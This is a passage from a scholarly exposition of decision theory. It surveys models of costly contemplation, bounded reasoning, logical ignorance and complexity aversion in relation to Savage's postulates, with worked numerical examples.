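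For each way of thinking, Ergin and Sarver's general formula similarly subtracts the value the agent assigns to a menu from the benefit before costs, and takes the largest difference over all menus. For the diner, the largest difference is 10 − 7 = 3. When her choice counts half the time, the difference is only 5 − 3 = 2, because she does not plan. If the agent never uses some way of thinking, the formula gives only the lowest cost consistent with her choices.

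The observer still cannot separate how probable a taste is from how strong it is. For example, a 1/3 chance of caring about a dish with strength 2 has the same effect on her choices among menus as a 2/3 chance of caring about it with strength 1. Ergin and Sarver therefore combine the two in a single weight. In this reduced form,

V(A) = max over μ of { ∫ [max over p in A of u(p)] μ(du) − c(μ) }.

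Here p is a lottery in the menu, u is a taste the agent might have after contemplating, and μ assigns each taste its combined weight. Each way of contemplating corresponds to one μ. By the uniqueness theorem, the agent's preferences determine the relevant set of μ's and their costs, except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Savage's utilities.

The method can also distinguish a cost of thinking from a fixed limit on thinking. The diner prefers the seafood menu, worth 7, to a single dish worth 6.5. If her choice counts only half the time and she otherwise gets a dish worth 0, the menu is worth 3 and the single dish 3.25, so her preference reverses. Suppose instead that planning costs her nothing but she has time to plan only one menu. The seafood menu is then worth 10 when her choice always counts and 5 when it counts half the time, so she prefers it to the single dish in both cases.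 Ergin and Sarver show that a preference of the general kind fits a model with a fixed limit exactly when mixing two menus with the same fixed dish never changes how they are ranked.

They also use the representation to answer the regress problem. If choosing how much to contemplate is difficult, one can add a cost for that choice, and then a cost for choosing how to make it. However, any finite series of such problems can be rewritten as a single problem of the original kind, and an observer who sees only choices among menus can't tell the two apart. The formula also describes what the agent does, so it makes no sense to ask whether she can do it. This answer is enough for an observer who wants to describe her choices, but an agent who wants to know whether to plan the seafood menu still has to work that out.

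In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (2022), the economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta ask instead when a person's decision to stop thinking will look like a comparison of costs and benefits. They find that fairly weak conditions on her reasoning are enough. Some behaviour does not seem to fit, such as choking under pressure, when higher stakes make someone reason worse.

### Leaving cases until they arise

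The diner's cost is a fixed amount of utility, but thinking may also be costly because it delays everything else. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009) model this kind of cost in *Thinking ahead*. They work out how it would affect the order in which someone thinks about future cases, but don't infer it from preferences. A person who follows Savage's "look before you leap" would think through all of the cases before acting.

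In a 2005 draft, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud consider someone who can pay I to start a project. One period later, one of two equally likely states arises, and she chooses between a safe act and a risky one. She knows what the safe act pays. For each state, she can find out what the risky act pays by thinking, either before or after she invests. Each period of thinking succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails she has to try again in the next period. A payoff one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is less than 1. Having to think before receiving a payoff therefore multiplies its value, on average, by

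λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, for example, the factor is about 0.91.

Suppose the safe act pays 10 and the risky act is equally likely to pay 16 or 6. The investor has three strategies. She can invest at once and think only about the state that arises, work out both states before investing, or start by working out one state. Under the third strategy, she invests if the risky act pays 16 in that state, and otherwise works out the other state before investing. The table gives the value of each strategy for three levels of I.

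| Cost of the investment | Think when the state arises | Step by step | Work out both states first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.64 | 7.36 | 7.19 |
| 6 | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.71 |
| 8 | 2.64 | 3.02 | 3.06 |

If she thinks first, she receives the returns sooner after paying for the investment, but the project starts later. When the investment is cheap, she loses too much by postponing a profitable project, so she invests and thinks about only one state. When the investment is expensive, the project yields little profit, so she loses less by postponing it.

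The step-by-step strategy saves effort, like the businessman's policy of analysing a second case only if the first was favourable. But the investor stops analysing after good news. She would have invested anyway, so she thinks ahead only to act faster later, and good news makes her more eager to begin.

When the decision-maker does think step by step, she should start with the likelier state, and if one state is easier to think through, with the easier one. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also find that when there are too many future cases to work through, she does best to act on a guess and leave all her thinking until one of them arises. Such postponement may be visible in contracts. Their *Satisficing Contracts* shows that two parties who find deliberation costly may leave some future transactions open and specify only who will decide them.

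### Preferring a smaller menu

In Ergin and Sarver's model, adding options never makes a menu worse, because the agent can ignore them. They assume that reading the menu takes no effort and that only working out what she likes does. In *The Price of Flexibility* (2008, published in 2013), Ortoleva allows a larger menu to be worse. He imagines someone choosing among three phone companies. The first offers three calling plans, the second offers those and three more, and the third offers forty, including those six. She may prefer the second company to the first because it offers more plans, but also prefer it to the third because she does not want to choose among forty.

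Ortoleva represents such preferences by

W(A) = Σ over s of μ(s) [max over y in A of u(y, s)] − C(A).

The first part is what the menu would be worth if thinking had no cost, and C(A) is the expected cost to her of choosing from it. For example, if the menus of three, six and forty plans were worth 8, 10 and 11 before this cost, and the costs were 1, 2 and 5, their net values would be 7, 8 and 6.

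To separate the two parts, Ortoleva uses lotteries over menus in which the agent must choose from every menu before she learns which choice counts, like the diner who plans before the toss. Under his axioms, her preferences between these lotteries reveal how she would rank menus if thinking took no effort. He calls her thinking-averse if her actual preferences also place a single option above a menu whenever this ranking does. A single option requires no thought, so the effort of choosing can only make the menu less attractive.

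With further axioms, C(A) is the sum of a search cost, which grows with the number of options, and an introspection cost. The introspection cost depends on the coarsest partition that would let her pick the best option. If one calling plan were best however much she used her phone, she would not need to distinguish any cases. If one plan suited heavy users and another light users, she would have to work out which kind she was.

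It seems she could look at six of the forty plans and ignore the rest. Ortoleva's agent does the thinking needed to find the best option on the whole menu, whereas Ergin and Sarver's agent can settle for an option that may not be the best. An experiment by Salgado (2006), which Ortoleva describes, suggests that some people do not simply ignore options. Participants who had to choose from 50 lotteries could ask a computer to replace them with five picked at random, which they had not seen. About 48% did so, compared with 32% when there were 25 lotteries. They could have looked at any five of the 50 themselves and had the same prospects. Regret does not seem to explain this, because participants behaved in much the same way when they knew they would never learn which lottery had been best.

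### Whether the agent pays to think or to observe

An observer who can calculate that the diner bears a cost of 3 still cannot tell from the calculation what causes it. Suppose she knows her own tastes perfectly but not whether the tuna or the salmon is fresher. She can telephone the restaurant and ask, but the trouble of calling has a cost of 3. An uninformed choice is worth 6 and an informed one 10, and the same is true of the steak restaurant. Every number in the two tables about her stays the same. She would still rather wait for the coin toss, but now to avoid an unnecessary telephone call.

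The formulas do not distinguish the two explanations because Ergin models contemplation as an observation. The agent finds out which event of a partition holds, and the only difference is that the events concern her tastes. Ergin and Sarver say that their formula closely resembles the one for acquiring costly information. Models of rational inattention, in which people choose how much information to take in, use the same kind of formula. De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017) show in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs* how to infer the cost of information from what people will pay for sets of options. They say this cost may depend on time, effort and cognitive resources, among other things. In *Foundations for Optimal Inattention*, the agent also chooses a partition at a cost, and then an act for each event, but the cost is that of paying attention.

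A preference for waiting can have causes other than a cost of thinking or of observing. *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2012) explains preferences about when uncertainty resolves by supposing that the agent takes an unobserved action between two stages of receiving information. The action may be contemplation, but another special case of the model represents aversion to ambiguity.

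The agent's final choice from the menu may provide further evidence. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (2018), an agent who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes also prefers larger menus to smaller ones, but she later chooses differently from Ergin's agent. A diner's final order can therefore count against one model of her, but it can't distinguish thinking from observing if she would order the same thing either way.

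An experimenter could instead tell the diner which fish is fresher before the toss. If she then no longer cared whether she planned before or after the toss, she had probably been avoiding the telephone call. If she still preferred to wait, she would be avoiding some other effort, perhaps working out what she wants. The businessman in the earlier example would pass this test for costly thinking, since news of the winner was worth nothing to him by itself.

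Thinking can remain difficult even after the agent has all the information. Yi Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies an agent who receives a signal and knows exactly how it was produced, but has to calculate how probable the signal is in each state. An investor reading a company's accounts may be in this position. Liu proves, under a standard assumption about computation, that no method can always find the best act in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless a single act is best in every state. This holds even if there are only two possible signals. An investor who finds the calculation too hard may choose as if she had never read the accounts. An observer who saw only her choices could then wrongly conclude that she had avoided the effort of reading them, when she had read them but not done the calculation.

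## The view that the postulates should be weakened

Under Savage's postulates, an unfinished calculation counts as an inconsistency. An investor who has read a company's accounts but has not worked out what they imply may rank two investments in the wrong order, and she is then inconsistent even if the calculation would have taken a year. Several writers have changed the postulates so that such an agent can be rational, or at least so that a formula can describe her choices.

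### A smaller ranking for an ideal agent

The mildest change still assumes that the agent reasons perfectly but requires her to rank fewer acts. Gaifman and Liu remove two assumptions that Savage's proof needs but that are not among his seven postulates.

Savage assumes that whenever the agent has probabilities for an infinite sequence of events, she also has a probability for the event that at least one of them holds. He admitted that this might seem peculiar, since he required probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, but he saw no other way to complete the proof. Gaifman and Liu found a way to do without the assumption. On their version, someone who keeps tossing a coin needs a probability for every event that a finite number of tosses can settle, but not for the event that the coin lands heads sooner or later. Their version is slightly less precise. In Savage's system, every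 event has a part with exactly a third of its probability. Finitely many tosses of a fair coin can't give exactly a third, but they can get as close as she likes (ten tosses give 341/1,024), which is enough to define utilities.

Savage also assumes that for every consequence there is an act that yields it in every state. Gaifman and Liu imagine a traveller who chooses a plane over a train and finds that the airline has cancelled the flight. Arriving by plane is impossible in that state, yet Savage's theory requires the traveller to rank an act that yields it there. Gaifman and Liu's own proof needs only two of these constant acts, one better than the other. Expected utility is still Σ P(Bᵢ)u(fᵢ), but only for acts with finitely many consequences, which they consider enough for any real decision.

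None of this helps the investor, because Gaifman and Liu assume an agent with unlimited powers of deduction. They say that their theory is more realistic about what she has to imagine, but not about what she can compute. She must still rank infinitely many acts without effort or mistakes.

### Worlds that the agent has not ruled out

In his reply to Savage, *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking tried to make the theory more realistic by replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person has worked out. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this idea into rules for holding and revising probabilities.

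A world is personally possible for someone if nothing she has observed, proved or thought through has ruled it out. A world with finitely many primes may be personally possible for a person who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many.

The change affects de Finetti's argument that incoherent prices expose a bookie to a sure loss. Suppose a woman has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, but has not examined C closely enough to notice that it means "A or B". She gives A a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.3. She would therefore buy for $4.90 a ticket that pays $10 if A is true, and sell for $3.10 a ticket that pays $10 if C is true.

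| World | Her gain from the A ticket | Her gain from the C ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C both true | $5.10 | −$6.90 | −$1.80 |
| A false, C true | −$4.90 | −$6.90 | −$11.80 |
| A and C both false | −$4.90 | $3.10 | −$1.80 |
| A true, C false | $5.10 | $3.10 | $8.20 |

She loses in every world except the one in the last row, which is logically impossible. But she has not ruled that world out, so it is personally possible for her, and the bets do not look like a sure loss to her. On Pettigrew's account, choosing an option is irrational if another option is better in every world that is personally possible for the agent, and her bets pass this test.

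A theorem of de Finetti's gives the general condition. For each world w in a set W, let v_w(X) be 1 if the sentence X is true in w and 0 if it is false. A person's probabilities c avoid a sure loss over W exactly when there are weights λ_w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every sentence X

c(X) = Σ λ_w v_w(X).

If W is the set of logically possible worlds, this condition is equivalent to the ordinary rules of probability. Pettigrew instead takes W to be the set of worlds that are personally possible for the agent, so the condition becomes stricter as the agent reasons.

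| What she has worked out | Worlds left | What her probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | no restriction |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | c(C) is no smaller than c(A) or c(B), and no larger than their sum |
| Also, A and B are not both true | 3 | c(C) = c(A) + c(B) |

Savage's theory has no rule for how an hour of thinking should change a ranking. Pettigrew's rule is to remove the worlds that the reasoning has ruled out and scale up the remaining weights to add up to 1. In his example, someone at the second stage gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. Her weights are 2/12 for the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. She then finishes a truth table and finds that A and B are not both true. The other three weights become 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10, so her new probabilities for A, B and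 C are 1/10, 6/10 and 7/10.

Observation and case analysis have the same effect, since both rule out worlds. Pettigrew does not try to explain how reasoning rules out a world, so his rule applies only once the agent has a result.

The expected utility of an act a is now Σ λ_w u(a, w), summed over the personally possible worlds. This keeps Savage's formula but drops his requirement that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability. These rules allow for limits on the agent's reasoning but don't account for the effort it takes.

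### Impossible states derived from preferences

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) explains why it is unattractive to seek the same result by adding impossible states to Savage's theory and changing nothing else. Lipman imagines an agent who can choose between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible state, so Savage's agent must take it.

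Suppose we add states in which the digit is something else. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and thinks each might take any of ten values, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states. She must then rank every act defined on these states, and it is odd to model someone who finds thinking difficult this way. We would also need a reason to include some impossibilities and leave out others, such as a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200. Savage's theory also requires sensible preferences given any event. Lipman asks what an agent should prefer among three envelopes on learning that the first has $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

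He therefore keeps the usual acts and derives the impossible states from the agent's behaviour. He starts with her preferences after she receives various sets of sentences as information. Two sets I and J are logically equivalent if they hold in the same possible states. If her preferences after I and after J are also the same, Lipman says that she recognises the equivalence. He then adds impossible states until I and J hold in exactly the same states, possible and impossible, whenever she recognises their equivalence, and in different states whenever she does not. His formula is that, given I, she finds f at least as good as g exactly when

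E[u(f*(s)) given S*(I)] ≥ E[u(g*(s)) given S*(I)].

Here S*(I) is the set of all states, possible or not, in which I holds, and f* is the act f with consequences added for the impossible states.

In an example where the certain payment is $190 instead of $100, the agent at first takes the payment, then switches to the box when someone tells her that the digit is not 1. The news followed from what she already knew, but it changed her preference, so she had not recognised the equivalence. Adding one impossible state, in which the box is empty, is enough to represent her preferences. If that state has probability 0.1 and she values money in proportion to its amount, the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to her before the news and $200 after it.

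Lipman gives exact conditions under which such a set of states exists. A set of information I is at least as informative as a set J if adding J to I does not change how she responds, or if she recognises the two as equivalent. This relation must be transitive, and I must be at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each single sentence in J. If a utility function can also represent her preferences after each set of information, and one of two further technical conditions holds, her preferences fit the formula.

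Transitivity excludes one of the most natural limits on thinking, a limit on time. Suppose an agent has only ten minutes, and each step of a proof takes her ten minutes. She can deduce J from I, and K from J, but she doesn't have time to get from I to K. Lipman acknowledges that his model cannot represent her. The condition on single sentences causes a similar problem if she has time to prove either of two lemmas but not both.

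The conditions do not include P2. Lipman shows that even an agent who recognises every logical equivalence but violates P2 can maximise expected utility on a suitably enlarged set of states. This makes the formula very flexible, but an agent's fitting it is much weaker evidence of consistency than it was for Savage.

The model also distinguishes pieces of information without distinguishing acts. The box and a certain $200 pay the same in every possible state, so they are still one act, and the agent cannot value them differently at the same time. Lipman suggests that a later theory could define acts on sentences instead of states. He leaves the cost of computation to later work, but proposes a way to infer it. If an agent thinks harder when more depends on her choice, her set of states should become finer, and an observer could use that change to estimate the cost of the extra thinking.

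### Acts as programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) build acts out of sentences. They observe that real options, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", do not come with a list of states. Their agent has a finite number of simple choices and tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. She combines the choices and tests into programs such as "if the Republican wins, buy the property; otherwise keep the money". Blume, Easley and Halpern derive the states and consequences from her preferences over these programs.

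They do not require her to compare every pair of programs, so P1 becomes optional. The reasons they list for her having no preference include a lack of time for computation and its excessive cost. They replace P2 with a condition called cancellation. It applies to two lists of programs of the same length that, whatever the answers to the tests, lead to each simple choice the same number of times. If she finds each program on the first list, except the last, at least as good as the program in the same position on the second, then she must find the last program on the second list at least as good as the last program on the first.

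For example:

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | buy whoever wins | buy only if the Republican wins |
| Last pair | never buy | buy only if the Democrat wins |

Whoever wins, each list leads to one purchase and one decision not to buy. So if the businessman finds buying whoever wins at least as good as buying only if the Republican wins, he must find buying only if the Democrat wins at least as good as never buying. P2 requires the same, because the options in each comparison differ only in whether he buys if the Democrat wins. Blume and colleagues prove that cancellation implies transitivity and the equivalent of P2. Their agent has fewer programs to rank than Savage's has acts, but she must rank them just as consistently.

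When preferences may be incomplete, they use a slightly stronger form of cancellation. They prove that it holds exactly when there are states, outcomes and a set of pairs (p, u), each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, such that the agent finds program a at least as good as program b if and only if

Σ p(s)u(a(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(b(s)) for every pair (p, u) in the set.

If she can compare all the programs, one pair is enough, and the states can be the possible combinations of answers to her tests. If she cannot compare them all, each state also specifies one way she might complete her ranking. For instance, if she has no tests and cannot decide between two shares, there are two states, one for each order she might rank them in.

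When Blume and colleagues' agent works out how two programs compare, the result is an event, and she can condition on it just as she would on the result of the election. In Savage's theory, by contrast, an hour of arithmetic corresponds to no event. However, we may learn little about the agent's probabilities from her choices. Suppose the businessman likes the property and would rather buy only if the Republican wins than only if the Democrat wins. Any probability above 1/2 for a Republican victory fits his preferences among these programs.

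Since tests are sentences, the agent may also treat two descriptions of one event as different. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982) on treatments for lung cancer. One group read how many of 100 patients survive surgery or radiation therapy, and another read how many die. The figures were equivalent (90 surviving an operation means 10 dying), but 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second. An agent must be indifferent to the wording if its theory of the world includes this equivalence, but otherwise it can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other without violating cancellation.

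The agent still recognises every equivalence that follows from logic alone. To relax this assumption too, Blume and colleagues allow states in which a sentence and its negation are both true, or neither is. They suggest then allowing only finitely many tests in her programs, as a further way to represent limited reasoning.

The theory still can't account for the effort of running a test. "If the Republican wins, buy; otherwise buy" leads to the same choice as "buy" in every case, so under cancellation the agent must be indifferent between them, even though the shorter program saves her from having to find out who won.

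### Descriptions that change the probabilities

In Savage's theory, dividing an event into smaller ones never changes what an act is worth. David Ahn and Haluk Ergin drop this feature in *Framing Contingencies* (2010). Their agent attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E, and when someone describes her options in terms of a partition π, the probability she gives to an event E in that partition is

ν(E) / Σν(E′),

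where the sum runs over all the events E′ in π. She then maximises expected utility with these probabilities.

Suppose an insurance policy pays $1,000 if its holder goes into hospital. The weights below are invented.

| Description | Weights | Probability of going into hospital | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital; no hospital | 1; 4 | 1/5 = 0.20 | $200 |
| Hospital through disease; hospital through accident; no hospital | 0.9; 0.6; 4 | 1.5/5.5 ≈ 0.27 | $273 |

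At a premium of $250, someone who values money in proportion to its amount would refuse the policy under the first description and buy it under the second. The probability rises because the weights of disease and accident add up to 1.5, while hospital alone has a weight of 1. If those two weights added up to 1, the description would make no difference.

Blume and colleagues mention a similar finding by Johnson and colleagues (1993), that people would pay more for hypothetical insurance that covered hospitalisation for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason. They also note that an earlier version of Ahn and Ergin's model drew on the support theory of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who held that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

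For any one partition, the agent's preferences fit ordinary expected utility and satisfy P2, but her preferences under different partitions need not agree. In the model, refining a partition takes no time or effort, and there is no limit on how fine it can be. The model can therefore represent how naming more cases changes her preferences, but not why she stopped naming them.

### Acts that lose value by being complicated

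A more direct way to represent the difficulty of an act is to subtract a charge for it. *Complexity Aversion* (2024) ranks acts by

V(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s)) − C(π_f),

where π_f is the partition that puts two states together when f has the same consequence in both, and C is the cost of that partition. A charge for each distinct payoff is a special case, so P2 can fail, as it did in the earlier example with three states.

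The independence axiom fails for the same reason, but part of it still holds. If we mix two acts with the same certain consequence in the same proportions, their partitions and charges do not change. The agent's preference therefore does not depend on which certain consequence we use, but it can depend on the proportions. Suppose an act has an expected utility of 7 and a charge of 0.25, so that its net value is 6.75 and she prefers it to a certain 6.5. If she had only a 1 in 10 chance of receiving whichever she chose, and otherwise received 0, the act would be worth 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 and the alternative 0.65, so her preference would reverse.

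This formula doesn't quite measure the cost of thinking, because it assigns a cost only to the act she chooses, however many others she examined. If she spends a day comparing twenty complicated acts and then picks a guaranteed payment, the formula assigns a cost of zero.

In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, Valenzuela-Stookey represents difficulty as a limit on which acts the agent can evaluate, instead of subtracting it from an act's value. She can evaluate simple acts, which divide the states into few enough groups, and she judges a more complicated act by comparing it with simple ones that are better or worse in every state. Suppose there are three equally likely states and she can handle at most two different payoffs, so she cannot directly evaluate an act that pays 9, 4 and 6. This act is never worse than one that pays 9, 4 and 4, which is worth about 5.67, and never better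 than one that pays 9, 6 and 6, which is worth 7. A guaranteed payoff of 6 lies between these bounds, so she cannot rank it against the complicated act, and P1 fails.

A cautious agent of this kind uses the lower bound, so she takes the certain 6. She satisfies the usual independence condition when all the acts are simple, but P2 can fail when changing a shared payoff makes a complicated act simple. If both options paid 9 in the third state, each would have only two payoffs, and she would prefer payoffs of 9, 4 and 9 to payoffs of 6, 6 and 9.

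One advantage of her caution is that she never ranks an act below another that has a worse outcome in every state, because any simple act that is no better than the worse act is also no better than the better one. An agent who subtracts a charge may rank the better act lower.

### Whether weaker postulates excuse bad reasoning

Savage wanted people to use his postulates to find their own mistakes. The man who thought four or five heads in five tosses more probable than heads on the first two could discover, by counting sequences, that his opinions were inconsistent. If the postulates apply only to what he has already worked out, his opinions don't violate them until he counts, so he has no reason to start. Weaker postulates allow more preferences, and some of those may be errors that a few minutes' thought would correct.

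This criticism affects the theories differently. Blume and colleagues take no position on whether it is irrational to treat equivalent descriptions differently. They measure the failure to treat them alike by the probability the agent gives to states in which one description holds and the other does not. Lipman also wants to describe preferences. He answers the complaint that impossible states are arbitrary by saying that they are no more arbitrary than utilities or subjective probabilities, which also serve to represent an agent's preferences. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict choices, but it doesn't help the man with the coins decide what to do.

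Pettigrew does want to say who is rational, so he must answer a further objection. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that a rule such as Pettigrew's is empty, because any statement might be false in some world that someone has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that each person must be certain of some statements, even though there is no statement that everybody must be certain of. He has proved many times, for example, that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he would be irrational to doubt it.

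Another objection is that a person who may fail to notice that a statement is true in every logically possible world may also fail to notice that it is true in every world she has not ruled out. Pettigrew answers that nobody can rule out all the worlds in which a statement is false without realising that they have done so. This is convincing when a single proof rules out all those worlds. It is less convincing when twenty separate pieces of reasoning each rule out a few, since noticing that none are left is itself a small case analysis.

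He answers the charge of excusing laziness with Good's theorem. A person ought to reason whenever she expects it to improve her choice by more than the reasoning costs.

One of his examples is a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is unsure whether "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p" is always true. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.6 and is offered a bet in which she wins $10 if the formula is always true and loses $10 otherwise. If she bets at once, she can expect 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2. If she first fills in the four rows of the table, she will bet only if the formula is true in every row, so she can expect 0.6 × $10 = $6. She therefore ought to fill in the table unless doing so costs her more than $4.

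This lets Pettigrew criticise an experienced logician for a doubt that he would excuse in a beginner, because the same proof takes the logician less effort. It also explains why an ideal agent should be logically omniscient. If reasoning takes her no effort, she ought to do all of it, but she may still be ignorant of facts that are expensive to observe.

In this theory, the effort of considering cases thus counts in a separate decision about whether to reason. The rules for probabilities merely permit limits, which leaves a gap because the student judges the value of the truth table by her own probabilities. If she started out certain, for no reason, that the formula fails, she would expect to gain nothing from checking it and wouldn't be obliged to. Pettigrew's condition permits that certainty before she has ruled out any worlds. Her probabilities for a few sentences may also fit many different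 weights on worlds. Pettigrew says that she must reason if reasoning is the better option under all of them, so she may be harder to criticise the fewer opinions she has.

### Judging an agent by her record

A person's record can show that she was certain without good reason, even when her probabilities do not. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer develop a standard that judges an agent by her record and does not require a complete and consistent ranking of acts. The agent faces an endless sequence of decisions, and each time she chooses an option and estimates its reward. The theory also includes hypotheses, which are procedures that a computer can carry out quickly. Each hypothesis recommends options and promises rewards.

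The agent must meet two conditions. First, her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than she expects from her own choice, she may continue to ignore it only if she has tested it repeatedly and received less than it predicted.

Suppose that in each round she can have 50 cents or a ticket that pays $10 if some new, remote digit of π is 2, and that she always takes the 50 cents. One hypothesis recommends the ticket every time and promises 95 cents. She has to test it, and if about one digit in ten is 2, the tickets bring in about $1 each. That is more than the hypothesis promised, so she can't go on rejecting it. Another hypothesis recommends the same tickets but promises $5. Her tests will show that the tickets bring in far less than that, so she may ignore it.

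Oesterheld and colleagues derive expected value rather than assume it. They prove that their agent learns to value lotteries at their average reward. This includes lotteries on mathematical facts that cannot be distinguished from random by any procedure fast enough to count as a hypothesis, and the agent never has to compute those facts. The theory limits which procedures she must consider but deducts nothing for each calculation.

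It also closes the gap in Pettigrew's account, since an agent who is certain for no reason that the tickets are worthless must still test the hypothesis that recommends them. But both conditions concern the long run. An agent could choose badly in her first million decisions and still satisfy them, so the businessman, who has one property to consider, cannot use them to judge whether he has thought about it enough.

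## Whether the cost can be written into the theory

If Savage's formula counted the effort of thinking among the things that happen to an agent, the businessman could use it to decide how long to study his one property. Thinking takes time and may leave a person tired, so it seems we could enter these effects in Savage's table, as he enters the trouble of washing a saucer.

### Effort as part of the consequence

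In the earlier example with three equally likely states, an agent lost 0.25 for each distinct payoff beyond the first. She preferred (6, 6, 6) to (9, 4, 6) but (9, 4, 9) to (6, 6, 9), which violated P2. Each consequence can be redefined to specify both a payoff and the effort spent, with one unit of effort for each 0.25 lost.

| Act | First state | Second state | Third state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
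| (6, 6, 6) | 6, no effort | 6, no effort | 6, no effort | 6.00 |
| (9, 4, 6) | 9, two units | 4, two units | 6, two units | 5.83 |
| (6, 6, 9) | 6, one unit | 6, one unit | 9, one unit | 6.75 |
| (9, 4, 9) | 9, one unit | 4, one unit | 9, one unit | 7.08 |

The first two acts no longer agree in the third state, because a payoff of 6 with no effort and a payoff of 6 after two units of effort are different consequences. Her preferences therefore don't violate P2. She also maximises expected utility if the utility of a consequence is its payoff minus 0.25 per unit of effort.

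The last two acts still agree in the third state, where both yield 9 after one unit. Under P2, her preference between them must stay the same if we replace this shared consequence with any other, such as 6 after one unit. She must therefore prefer an act that yields 9, 4 and 6, each after one unit of effort, to an act that yields 6 after one unit in every state. But by her own rule, an act with three different payoffs takes two units, so she has to rank an act she believes is impossible.

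### The rectangular field assumption

Savage's theorem relies on such acts because he counts every function from states to consequences as an act. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, calls this the rectangular field assumption, a term he takes from the philosopher John Broome, and lists it as an extra postulate, P0. In the example, three payoffs and three levels of effort make nine consequences, so there are 9³ = 729 acts. Only 27 of them fit the agent's rule about effort. Many of the others take two units of effort in one state and none in another, although she does her thinking before she knows which state holds. (Effort can depend on the state if she is unsure how long a calculation will take, but here it depends only on the act.)

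The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to impossible acts in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that they "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that a person can say whether an act would be attractive even if it is not available. Bradley thinks this reply underrates the problem. The consequence of a life-insurance payout is "paid and dead", and P0 requires an act that yields this consequence in a state where the policyholder is alive.

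Savage's reply is more convincing when the cost is effort. "Six after an hour's thought" doesn't contradict any of the three states, and we can imagine a helper who does the agent's thinking for her in some states and not in others. But the agent then has far more imaginary acts to rank. If each payoff of the tickets on the dozen eggs can come with any of ten levels of effort, the number of acts has 5,330 digits instead of 1,234. So including effort in the table increases how much the agent must already have thought through.

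Contradictions between states and consequences arise again when thinking makes someone miss an opportunity. Suppose a shop closes at either five or six, and an hour's thought would take a customer until half past five. Savage's theory requires "an hour's thought" to have the same value in every state, but the hour is worse for her if the shop closes at five. She could describe the consequence more fully, as "an hour's thought, and the shop already shut". But then P0 requires an act that yields this consequence in the state where the shop is still open. Bradley finds that, in general, the more fully we describe consequences to satisfy P3, the more impossible acts P0 adds.

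### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that does not need these acts. Their agent ranks propositions. States, acts and consequences are all propositions, and an act is a proposition that she can make true if she chooses. If the Sᵢ are the different ways in which an act A might turn out, its desirability is

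V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ given A) V(A and Sᵢ).

(Causal decision theorists dispute Jeffrey's use of the probability of Sᵢ given A, but effort enters their versions in the same way.)

For example, the businessman's best policy was to analyse the Republican case, and then the Democratic case only if the property came out at 80. If each analysis costs 2, this policy has three possible outcomes.

| How the policy turns out | Probability | Desirability |
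|---|---|---|
| Both cases come out at 80, and he buys | 1/4 | 80 − 4 = 76 |
| Only the first comes out at 80, and he keeps his money | 1/4 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| The first comes out at 0, and he keeps his money | 1/2 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

The average is 54.5, compared with 50 for keeping his money without thinking. The effort affects how desirable each outcome is, so the formula needs no separate term for it.

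The businessman still has to rank some odd propositions, such as "either the Republican wins and I think for an hour, or the Democrat wins and I don't", because the theory lets him combine any two propositions with "and" or "or". But this proposition may simply turn out to be true, whereas the corresponding act in Savage's theory would make the length of his thinking depend on an election that has not happened yet. The theory replaces P2 with an averaging condition: if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks no higher than the better and no lower than the worse. One disadvantage is that his preferences usually fit more than one assignment of probabilities, whereas preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates fit exactly one.

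More seriously for our purpose, Jeffrey and Bolker's theory can include the effort of a calculation but gives the agent no reason to make it. The figure of 54.5 depends on the businessman being uncertain how his analyses will come out. But if what he already knows implies that the property is worth 80 under the Republican, the theory requires him to give that proposition a probability of 1. As in Savage's theory, logically equivalent descriptions have the same place in the ranking. To give him a reason to calculate, we would also have to allow worlds that are impossible but that he has not ruled out, as Hacking and Pettigrew do.

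### Whether redescription can excuse any preference

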